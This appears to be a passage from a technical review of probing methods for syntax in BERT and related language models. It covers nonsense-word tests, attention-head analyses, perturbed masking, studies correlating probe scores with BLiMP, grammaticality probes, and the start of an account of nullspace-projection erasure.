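V-information does not replace description length, because it measures how well the best probe in a class can do, however many examples it takes to find that probe. A description length computed with the online code includes the bits needed to encode every example's label, even those encoded before the probe has learned much. With either method, the researcher still has to choose the class of probes.

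### What a controlled score establishes

The information-theoretic argument rules out reading a high probe score as evidence that BERT's vectors contain information about syntax that the sentence lacks. The other methods support a more limited claim about ease of extraction, that probes of a stated class, trained on a stated amount of data, can predict a property better from one representation than from another. Ease of extraction still depends on BERT's training. An untrained network may preserve every word of the sentence, but by Voita and Titov's measure, constituent labels are far easier to learn from trained vectors.

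A probe's score shows only how much that class of probe can extract. On ELMo, the bilinear probe found 89.0% of governors and the probe with two hidden layers found 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about the tree, although the larger probe's high control score makes the size of that difference hard to interpret. The bilinear probe's result alone would not have shown that the information it missed was absent from the vectors.

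BERT's own layers can compute different functions from those a probe computes. They may be able to use an encoding that a linear probe would miss, and a large probe may combine features in a way that no later layer of BERT does. Making a probe simpler reduces the risk of finding combinations that BERT doesn't use, but increases the risk of missing encodings that it can use.

Even a perfect choice of probe class would not show that BERT uses the property. In the earlier toy model, the output layer doesn't use coordinate b, although b tracks the subject's number perfectly. A probe trained on b would still do very well on every measure. It needs only one weight and is always right. Its selectivity is high, because b takes only two values and so the probe can't memorise random labels for thousands of words. It can be trained on a handful of examples, so the code is short. And if singular and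 plural are equally common, b has 1 bit of V-information about number, the maximum. All of these methods compare a probe's output with labels, and none involves running the rest of the model.

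## Checks with altered sentences, attention weights and masking

Limiting a probe's capacity doesn't stop it from using clues other than grammar. In "The dog chased cats", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, or because the words are neighbours. Several studies test for such clues by altering the test sentences or the grammatical annotation. Others look for syntax trees in BERT without training a probe.

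### Nonsense words

Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) points out that researchers rarely test probes on sentences like this. In ordinary text, meaning and grammar usually suggest the same links between words, so a high score doesn't show which of them the probe relies on.

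They therefore replaced content words with pronounceable nonsense, in the manner of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took nonsense words from an existing database and added regular endings by rule, which gave them 1,361 different words. They then replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a corpus of parsed web text, with random nonsense words of the same grammatical form wherever they had one. One result is "I povicated your briticists very much". English speakers can tell that "briticists" is the object of "povicated", and the sentence has the same correct tree as the original.

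Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained the structural probe and the perceptron-based parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested them on nonsense sentences. A probe that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

Every model's score fell. With the parser, UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combines static fastText vectors with BERT's position vectors.

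For the structural probe, the researchers measured the distance correlation. One of their baselines ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for each sentence length, so it scores the same on normal and nonsense sentences. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below even the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next. GPT-2 still beat all the baselines on UUAS, so this failure is specific to the structural probe and the distance correlation.

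Simple baselines do well partly because few trees are possible when links have no direction or label. Five words can form only 5³ = 125 such trees, and some are much more common than others. With directions and the 36 labels of Universal Dependencies, there are just over a billion possible trees.

Nonsense words also change more than the meaning of a sentence. They appear rarely or never in BERT's training data, and BERT probably splits most of them into fragments. Their vectors may therefore differ from those the probe trained on in ways unrelated to grammar. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), for example, groups Jabberwocky sentences with shuffled word lists as "off-manifold", which roughly means outside the range of ordinary text. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than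 of the models. They think a proper test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few words to do this.

Because of this objection, the 15.4-point drop is a poor estimate of how much the probes depend on meaning. But the objection doesn't explain BERT's remaining 20.4-point lead, which the probe achieved despite the unfamiliar words. The baseline already has word vectors and positions, so the lead must come from how BERT combines the words of a sentence.

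In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) made sentences meaningless without using nonsense words. They randomly swapped constituents in the Penn Treebank, which kept the grammar intact. Probes on four pretrained models still scored high. This suggests that unfamiliar words, and not only the loss of meaning, contributed to the drop in the Jabberwocky test. The comparison is loose, however, because these probes predicted constituents instead of distances, and a phrase that moves as a whole may keep its internal meaning.

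Part of the drop could also come from the models themselves. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tested structural priming, in which one sentence makes a model more likely to predict another with the same structure. The results with nonsensical first sentences, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", suggested that the encoding of structure is not fully independent of plausibility. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found considerable overlap in later language models between the neurons that matter for natural sentences and those that matter for Jabberwocky, so the two kinds of sentence don't seem to be handled by entirely separate systems.

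### Distance and nearby nouns

A probe can also get many links right by joining neighbouring words. To see how far this explains the scores, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences for their 2025 study. They varied the distance between subject and verb, the depth of the clauses and the number of other nouns. The sentences follow three patterns:

- Prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
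- Centre embedding: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Right branching: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They mostly discuss the left-to-right models, so some details may not apply to BERT.

The probe became less accurate as the distance between a subject and its verb grew. Adverbs can separate the two without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words was enough to lower the probe's accuracy on the subject-verb link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly with distance than the structural probe's.

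In natural text, the probes were also less accurate for links further from the root, and at depth 10 they were about as accurate as distances between the raw vectors. In right-branching sentences, where every subject is equally far from its verb, accuracy also tended to fall with depth, though it recovered somewhat in the last clause. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but also the closest together. Accuracy was higher for the inner pairs, so the distance between subject and verb seems to matter more than their depth.

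The predictability of the words had little effect on accuracy. The researchers measured predictability by *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding words. In natural text, accuracy hardly changed with surprisal. In the controlled sentences, it rose slightly when the governing word was surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was. Diego-Simón and his co-authors infer that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to sentences with long or deep links.

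This doesn't necessarily contradict the Jabberwocky results, because the two tests use different kinds of words. Unlike a nonsense word, a surprising word in ordinary text has a meaning, and its vector resembles those in the probe's training data. The definition of surprisal also suits Llama and Mistral better than BERT, because BERT doesn't predict words from the preceding context alone.

In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to both nouns, although only "keys" is its subject. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the correct tree links "moves" to "mouse", and "mouse" to "cat". If the probe links "moves" to both nouns, it can't also link "mouse" to "cat", because a tree can't contain a loop. The researchers report that when the probe made this error, it also missed the link between the preposition and its noun. Even with a single prepositional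 phrase, the probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones. The problem was somewhat milder with BERT-large, perhaps because BERT has access to the words on both sides.

The error was more common when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when they differed, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". The verb's form apparently helps the probe find the subject. The probe also made more errors when the verb had the wrong form, which fits this explanation.

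Hewitt and Manning had suggested that a model could make a verb agree with the noun nearest to it in the tree. That rule would fail if the tree placed both the subject and another noun one link from the verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close in Hewitt's four example sentences, but four are too few to show how often it also places the wrong noun close to the verb.

Diego-Simón and colleagues consider several explanations. The probes' training data consists largely of links between adjacent words, which could bias the probes towards short links. BERT and the other models might encode trees in a way that a linear map distorts, or might not encode them accurately. But the probes found the correct links far more often than the raw vectors or a baseline that used only word distance, so a preference for adjacent words can't account for everything they recover.

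### The choice of grammar

A probe's score also depends on what the researcher counts as the correct tree. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD) treats "chased" as the root and links it directly to "room", which governs "from". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which gives function words a larger role, makes "has" the root and places "from" between "chased" and "room". The correct distances between words in the tree therefore differ between the two schemes.

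In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained the structural probe on both schemes in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. They combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees, which they scored by *unlabelled attachment score* (UAS), the share of words assigned the right governor.

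On average, the probe recovered UD trees better than SUD trees. With multilingual BERT, the lead was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, it exceeded 10 points in the layers where the probe did best. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions, with SUD ahead in some layers.

The amount of training data didn't explain the difference. When Kulmizev and his co-authors cut every treebank to the size of the smallest, the gap between the schemes hardly changed. SUD trees were also no harder for an ordinary parser to learn. A parser that fine-tuned BERT averaged 89.9 UAS on UD and 89.6 on SUD, and the difference was not significant.

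The shape of the trees was a better predictor of UD's lead. SUD's extra function-word links make trees taller, with an average height of 5.91 links against 4.20 for UD. UD's lead tended to be larger in languages whose trees grew more from UD to SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. Japanese trees grow from 4.40 to 8.18 links, while Turkish trees grow only from 3.01 to 3.37. Turkish, like Basque and Finnish, expresses many relations through word endings instead of separate function words.

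The structural probe's score measures how well BERT's vectors fit a particular annotation, so these results don't show that the vectors follow one grammatical theory. The probe may be less accurate on taller trees because they contain longer distances. Alternatively, BERT's vectors may place content words such as "chased" and "room" close together, as UD does. The parser's results rule out a general difficulty with SUD, but they don't show which explanation is right, because the parser uses another method and can change BERT.

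### Attention heads

Some researchers look for grammar in BERT's attention weights instead of its vectors. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers has 12 attention mechanisms, called *heads*, that run in parallel, for a total of 144. For every word, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens in the input. The weights determine how much each token contributes to the head's output for that word.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each attention head as a classifier that needs no training. If a head gave "chased" the highest weight when processing "cats", they counted this as a prediction that "chased" governs "cats". They also tested the reverse, where the head gives the dependent the highest weight when processing its governor.

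They compared the heads with a baseline that always chooses the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, the best fixed choice is the word two places to the left, which correctly leads from "cat" to "chased" in "chased the cat". The table shows the best head and the best fixed distance for several relations in Wall Street Journal text.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
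| Determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads match a single relation remarkably well, even though nobody trained BERT on grammatical labels. No head does well across all relations, and the best one is only 8.2 points better than linking each word to its neighbour. The result for subjects, the relation that agreement depends on, is also fairly weak. The heads need no training, but choosing the best of 144 for each relation requires a labeled corpus.

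Attention can also be high where it has little effect. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to a special token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues calculated how sensitive BERT's loss was to the attention on this token and found that, from layer 5 on, changing it would hardly affect BERT's predictions. They suggest that a head attends to the token when the head's usual function doesn't apply. For example, in the head that matches direct objects, words other than nouns mostly attend to the token.

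A classifier trained on all the attention weights, to test how much grammar the heads contain together, reached a UAS of 61. Adding static word vectors, so that the classifier could rely on different heads for different words, raised this to 77. The same classifier reached only 30 when the contextual layers had random weights. A small network without BERT, which used word vectors and the distance between words, reached 58. Attention alone is therefore only slightly better than word vectors and distance, but attention and word vectors together are much better than either baseline.

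Clark and his co-authors compared their score of 77 with the structural probe's UUAS of about 80 and inferred that BERT's vectors contain little more syntactic information than its attention weights. They acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable, since theirs counts directed links and the probe's counts undirected ones. The inference is also doubtful because both scores are lower bounds, so their similarity is weak evidence of how much syntactic information the vectors or the weights contain in total.

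They also say they wanted to know what the heads had learned, and that a head could match a grammatical relation without the model always using it.

### Masking words in pairs

In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) build whole syntax trees without training a probe or choosing an attention head. They measure how much each word influences the vector that BERT computes for every other word. In "The dog chased cats", they first mask "dog" and record the vector at its position. They then mask "chased" as well and record the vector at the position of "dog" again. The distance between the two vectors measures the influence of "chased" on "dog".

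A four-word sentence has 12 such influences, since the influence of "dog" on "chased" can differ from that of "chased" on "dog". BERT has to process ten versions of the sentence to get them, four with one word masked and six with two. A standard parsing algorithm then finds the tree whose links have the largest total influence.

The table shows results for short English sentences from the Wall Street Journal and for PUD, a treebank of 1,000 English sentences. All methods received the correct root, which may have raised the scores slightly.

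| Method | Short sentences, UAS | PUD, UAS | PUD, UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, trained BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| Each word linked to the next | 49.5 | 35.0 | 39.9 |
| Masking, untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 | – |

Training makes a large difference, but the trees score only 6.7 to 9.1 UAS points higher than the chain. Wu and his co-authors conclude that the relations they recover are mostly simple and local. Their method did little better than an always-right-branching tree at finding constituents, with an F1 of 42.1 compared with 39.8 on the standard Penn Treebank test set.

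Reviewers found these scores underwhelming. The researchers replied that BERT's own structure need not match a linguist's, since the method isn't trained on annotated trees. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, their tree makes "on" the head of "Sunday", while the annotation does the reverse. Both analyses have defenders, and the tree here follows SUD's convention rather than UD's. Such differences in direction don't affect UUAS, which may be why the lead over the chain is larger on that measure, at 12.2 points.

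Wu and colleagues tested whether BERT's trees are useful even where they differ from the annotation by giving them to a classifier that judges opinions in reviews. Its accuracy was 75.99% on laptop reviews and 81.21% on restaurant reviews, compared with 76.08% and 80.98% with trees from an ordinary parser. Even simple chains gave 74.39% and 80.82%, so this task is not very sensitive to the quality of the trees.

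A variant of the method, closer to BERT's training task, measures how much masking the second word lowers the probability of the correct first word, instead of comparing vectors. The resulting trees had a UAS of 52.7 on the short sentences and 34.1 on PUD, slightly below the chain. So the grammatical structure was clearer in the changes to BERT's vectors than in those to its predictions.

Masking removes the concern that a probe has learned the task, but word meaning can still confound the results. If "chased" influences "dog", the reason could be that "chased" is its verb or that dogs often chase things. Masking a word in the input also removes everything about it at once, so the method can show that one word influences another but not which property of the word is responsible.

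### Predicting the vectors from grammar

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses the overlap between grammar and word identity by reversing the direction of the probe. Its *encoding probe* is a linear regression that predicts the model's vectors from linguistic features. The probe's score is the share of the variation in the vectors that it leaves unexplained.

For BERT-base, one set of features describes syntax, including a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation and its depth in the tree. The other set is the word's static fastText vector. Shen and her co-authors fit the regression with both sets, then with each set left out in turn. Suppose it leaves 50% of the variation unexplained with all the features, 55% without syntax and 70% without the word vectors. Then only syntax can explain 5 points of the variation, and only the word vectors can explain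 another 20. Variation that both sets can explain isn't credited to either.

In the experiment, on audiobook transcripts, removing either set of features made the predictions worse, and removing the word vectors consistently worsened them more. The researchers conclude that word identity can't fully explain why probes can decode syntax. Conditional probing addresses a similar question, but the encoding probe puts the contributions of different features on a common scale.

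The syntactic set also includes a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, so some of the contribution attributed to syntax could come from BERT's position vectors. Shen and her co-authors also caution that a set's contribution depends on how many features it has and how detailed they are.

A probe can decode a feature even if it explains little of the variation. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, a probe could decode speech sounds from the top layers, where they explained almost none of the variation. A feature with a small share can also be important to the model. One direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space could determine the form of a verb while adding very little to the total variation. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational, and it can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations.

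## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

If language models use the grammatical information that probes find, one might expect a model with high probe scores to do well on tests of grammar. Researchers can check this by comparing probe scores with test results, without altering anything inside the model.

### BERT on sentences with attractors

Within months of BERT's release, Goldberg (2019) tested it on the agreement task in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, masking the verb in each sentence. He expected BERT to do badly because attention receives word order only through the position vectors.

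The first set of sentences came from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia collection. Every noun between the subject and the verb was an attractor. BERT-base chose the right verb form in 97% of the sentences with one attractor and 97% of the 254 sentences with four.

BERT may have seen some of the earlier test sentences, because its training text included Wikipedia. Word meaning can also help it match verbs to subjects, since "bark" is more likely to go with "dogs" than with "trees". Goldberg therefore also used nonsense sentences by Gulordava and colleagues, who had replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. BERT-base scored 83% and BERT-large 80%, compared with 74% for Gulordava's LSTM. Only 72 of these 383 sentence pairs contain an attractor, and BERT-base did almost as well with one attractor (81%) as with none (84%). BERT's lower score on the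 nonsense sentences therefore seems to come more from the strange wording than from the attractors.

The third set contained sentences that Marvin and Linzen had written to test particular patterns. The table shows the percentage correct for some of these patterns, along with Marvin and Linzen's results for an LSTM and for people.

| Position of the verb | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
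|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject, simple sentence | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| After an object relative clause | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | 95 | 99 | 84 | 78 |
| Inside a complement clause | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |

"The game that the guard hates is bad" illustrates two of these patterns. "Is" comes after the relative clause and agrees with "game", while "hates" is inside it and agrees with "guard". A model that made every verb agree with the most recent noun would get "hates" right but get "is" wrong whenever the nouns differed in number. A model that always used the first noun would have the opposite problem. BERT does well on both verbs, so neither rule can explain its success.

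The comparison with the LSTM is not strict. BERT had more training text and has access to the words after the verb, which can reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "The boys are students", for instance, the plural "students" suggests "are". For this reason Goldberg left out "is" and "are" in the first two sets. He also had to drop verbs that BERT's vocabulary splits into several tokens, which removed 23,368 of the 152,300 constructed pairs.

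Goldberg concluded that "real syntactic generalization" was taking place. The scores show that information about the subject's number reaches the masked position, but they don't show in what form. BERT could compute distances in a syntax tree and pick the noun closest to the verb in that tree, or it could copy the subject's number to the masked position without representing the rest of the tree. Goldberg left the mechanism to future research.

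Success at agreement also doesn't mean that BERT relies on grammar everywhere. The review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) contrasts the syntactic information that researchers had recovered from BERT's vectors with evidence that BERT is insensitive to malformed input. It argues that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT doesn't need that knowledge for its tasks, and it considers the second more likely.

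### Decoding a property that training made irrelevant

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network encodes only what its task requires. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, they made a property useless for the task and then probed for it. The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected those in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense can't help a network classify these pairs, because it is always the same. They built similar training sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

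They trained one network on each controlled set and another on an equally large random sample of the full collection. They then trained a probe to predict the property from each network's sentence vectors, using a new set of sentences that included both values. The words carrying the property in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. A probe that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time.

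The table shows the probe's accuracy for two versions of a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. One started training with GloVe vectors, which are static word vectors, and the other started with random word vectors.

| Property | GloVe, random sample | GloVe, controlled | Random start, random sample | Random start, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
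| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the property irrelevant hardly changed the probe's accuracy. The controlled networks also did slightly better than the others on inference pairs with the same restriction, so training without variation in the property did not hurt their performance.

The GloVe vectors explain much of this. They already contain information about tense and number, and nothing in the inference task trains the network to remove it. With random starting vectors, accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower but stayed well above 50%. Even then, accuracy did not depend on whether the property had varied in training.

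Ravichander and her co-authors found the same thing in an artificial task where they controlled every regularity. An LSTM had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. In half of the strings, chosen independently of the right answer, they inserted a "c" at a random place after the first letter. A probe could still detect the "c" from the LSTM's final state considerably better than chance. When they made the LSTM smaller, its accuracy on the task stayed about the same but the probe's fell. A large network may therefore keep irrelevant information because it has room for it.

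These experiments are direct evidence that a property can be decodable even when the task does not require it. The earlier toy model also showed this, but its spare coordinate was built in, whereas the unneeded information here arose from ordinary training. The experiments do not show that the controlled networks ignore tense, because training only on past-tense sentences neither rewards nor penalizes a network for making its answers depend on tense. Testing whether they do would require changing the encoding of tense and seeing whether the answers change.

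None of these networks is BERT, and it would be hard to run the same control on BERT. Almost any grammatical property helps to predict some masked word, so training on masked words rewards encoding number and tense. BERT therefore plausibly uses some encoding of them, but not necessarily the one a probe finds.

### Tree probes and minimal pairs in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores also behave more grammatically. It covered 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including close relatives of BERT such as RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and left-to-right models such as GPT-2 and Llama, but not BERT itself.

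They measured behaviour with a benchmark from *BLiMP* (2019), which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable. For example, a model should give "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" a higher probability than the same sentence with "donates". Linguists wrote the templates that generated the sentences, and crowd workers' judgments confirmed the labels. The sets cover about a dozen grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb agreement.

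A left-to-right model assigns a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A masked model can't do this, so Agarwal and his co-authors instead masked each token in turn and added up the log probabilities of the original tokens.

To measure how well each model encodes syntax, the researchers trained three linear probes on parsed Wall Street Journal text. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second was a variant that rotates the vectors and then rescales each dimension, which earlier work had found less prone to memorising the training trees. The third predicts each word's governor, so its score, the UAS, depends on the direction of links. Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vectors at later layers to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning.

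A model with generally good vectors might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, even if the two had nothing else in common. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This requires information about word meaning but not about sentence structure.

They then fitted a straight line through 32 points, one per model:

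BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

Both quantities are averages over all the sets. The probe score covers only the acceptable sentence of each pair.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Governor probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model with a UUAS 10 points higher would on average be 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if probe scores and accuracy were unrelated, here about 12%. Adjusted R² estimates the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe score explains, here about 5%. Adding the control probe as a second predictor reduced the slope to 0.109 and did not meaningfully improve the fit.

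Agarwal and his colleagues repeated the analysis for each phenomenon and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. The slope for subject-verb agreement was slightly negative (−0.108) and far from significant, though they might have expected the closest relation there, since the subject is one link from its verb in the tree.

### The exception, and two finer comparisons

The only significant relation was with anaphor agreement, as in "The cats licked themselves" versus the ungrammatical "The cats licked itself". For the structural probe, the relation had a slope of 0.165 (p = 0.019) and explained about 27% of the variation. For the rotating variant, it explained about 36%.

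Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because their control probe, which tests for word meaning, was also significantly related to one set of grammatical pairs, those testing irregular word forms. A single match between a syntax probe and a grammatical test is therefore weak evidence. They also suggest that the result may be an artefact of near-ceiling accuracy, as nearly all the models were at least 93% accurate on anaphor agreement.

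This is a reasonable warning, but it does not refute the result. The relation remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and adding the control probe left the slope almost unchanged, at 0.168. The control probe succeeded on a different phenomenon, which shows that such matches can occur without syntax, but not that this one did.

A score for the whole tree might also be too coarse. "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" has six links, and only the one between "guests" and "donate" decides the verb form. A probe that misses just that link still has a UUAS of 83%. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of sentence pairs and checked, for each pair, whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. Two sets concerned subject-verb agreement. The other two tested the choice between "what" and "that" before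 a clause with a missing object, as in "I know what the boy bought". For most models, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs in three of the four sets.

What such a figure means depends on how often each outcome occurs. If a probe finds the link in a share p of the pairs, the model is right in a share q, and the two are independent, they will match in

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

of the pairs. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7 this is 0.54. If both shares were 0.9, it would be 0.82, although the two would still be unrelated. A match of 40% to 60% is therefore about what one would expect from independent outcomes when both the probe and the model make many errors.

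Agarwal et al. also compared the UUAS of sentences whose pairs a model got right with that of sentences whose pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with a significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right. The test is weak where models do well, because a model with 98% accuracy gets only 20 pairs in a set wrong. But models made enough errors on the difficult sets for a comparison, and UUAS was still mostly a poor guide to whether a model got a pair right.

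### What a weak correlation can show

Agarwal and colleagues go too far in arguing that their negative result "preempts" the question of whether models use the representations that probes find. The argument has statistical problems and a logical one.

Thirty-two models are a small sample. The published slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model with 10 points higher UUAS would be expected to have 3 points higher BLiMP accuracy, a considerable difference given that the models' overall accuracies differ by only about 8 points. If the true correlation across models were 0.3, a study of this size would find a significant result only about 40% of the time. The models are also not independent, since they include four sizes of GPT-2 and five versions of Llama.

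The scores are also close together, with overall UUAS running from about 65% to 80%. With a slope of 0.133, this range corresponds to only 2 points of accuracy, which differences in training data or model size could easily hide. A sample that included poorly trained models, with low scores on both measures, might show a much stronger correlation, but that correlation might reflect only the general quality of the models.

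The logical problem would remain with any number of models. Here are three invented ones:

| Model | UUAS | Agreement accuracy | Agreement accuracy after erasing the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 84 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 82 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 84 | 50 |

The correlation between UUAS and accuracy is zero, yet every model depends completely on the encoding the probe found. The differences in accuracy come from something else, such as how well each model recognises rare nouns. A strong correlation wouldn't show whether the models use the encoding either, because more training could improve both scores without any model using what the probe reads. A correlation across models describes only the differences between them, so testing whether a particular model uses the encoding requires comparing that model before and after an intervention.

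The study is evidence against the common shortcut of using a tree probe's UUAS to judge which of two well-trained models handles English grammar better. Researchers should test the models' behaviour instead, and Agarwal and his colleagues recommend tests like BLiMP as the standard for this purpose. They also note that other kinds of probe might give different results.

### Grammaticality and probability

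The weak correlation might also partly reflect how behaviour was tested. BLiMP compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, and probability depends on much besides grammar. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common error, and is probably more likely to occur than many long, correct sentences about unusual events. Two studies from 2026 used probes to test whether models encode grammaticality separately from probability.

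In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using only the vector of the last token, usually a full stop. They probed six models, all versions of Llama, Gemma or OLMo, which process text from left to right.

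The probe also worked on BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler. For the largest Gemma model, it gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 88% of pairs, while the model's average log probability per token did so in 75%. The probe was ahead in all six models, though by only about a point in one. On BLiMP, its scores correlated only weakly with log probability, at 0.23 to 0.31. In pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, and probability was better than the probe at picking the more plausible one. So the probe isn't just recovering the sentence's probability, even though a different linear probe could predict much of that probability from the same vectors.

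The probe's advantage varied between phenomena. With the largest Gemma model, the probe was right on 95% of the subject-verb agreement pairs, compared with 83% for probability. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, probability did better, scoring 82% to the probe's 74%. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from labeled examples which feature to look for, while the probability score was not trained to detect errors.

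Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 left-to-right models. They averaged the vectors of the grammatical sentences and subtracted the average vector of the ungrammatical ones. The probe classifies a new sentence by whether its vector, after centring, points along the resulting direction or against it.

Their most direct test reversed the usual relation between grammar and probability. They fitted the probe to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that had learned to detect probability should then fail on new sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. But accuracy was modest to begin with. Even in five of the strongest models, the probes that beat their baseline on English averaged only 66.6%,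 where chance is 50%.

A sentence can be probable overall and still contain an improbable word, so controlling for the probability of the whole sentence does not control for the probability of each word. Li and Kim found no signal at the word before an error but a clear one at the error itself. The model probably gave the erroneous word a low probability, so the probe may partly detect a trace of that low probability instead of a separate judgment of grammaticality.

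Li and Kim also found that, in nearly all the models, some kinds of error were easier to detect with the probe and others with probability. They infer that grammatical information in the vectors does not necessarily reach the output probabilities. If so, BLiMP accuracy can understate what a model encodes, which could help explain Agarwal's weak correlations. Alternatively, the information might reach the output but be outweighed by other influences, such as word frequency. Li and Kim did not test these possibilities by changing the vectors, and they say the link between their grammaticality direction and the encoding of sentence structure is not yet established.

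## Removing a property to see whether BERT needs it

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe finds, researchers can remove the property from the model's vectors while it is running and measure whether its predictions get worse. This is more direct than comparing models, which can't show whether any one of them uses the property. But it is hard to remove the property without also removing other information.

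### Projecting out what a probe reads

A linear probe's output depends only on the part of a vector that lies along the direction of the probe's weights, so removing that part makes the probe useless. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact in an erasure method called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), developed mainly to keep classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender.

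If θ is the probe's weight vector and r is a word's vector, one step of the method replaces r with

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

Suppose θ = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1). The probe's output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and ‖θ‖² is 25, so r′ = (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The output is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The same formula brings the output to 0 for every other vector, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. If the probe adds a constant, its output is that constant for every word. The method is named after the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its output is 0.

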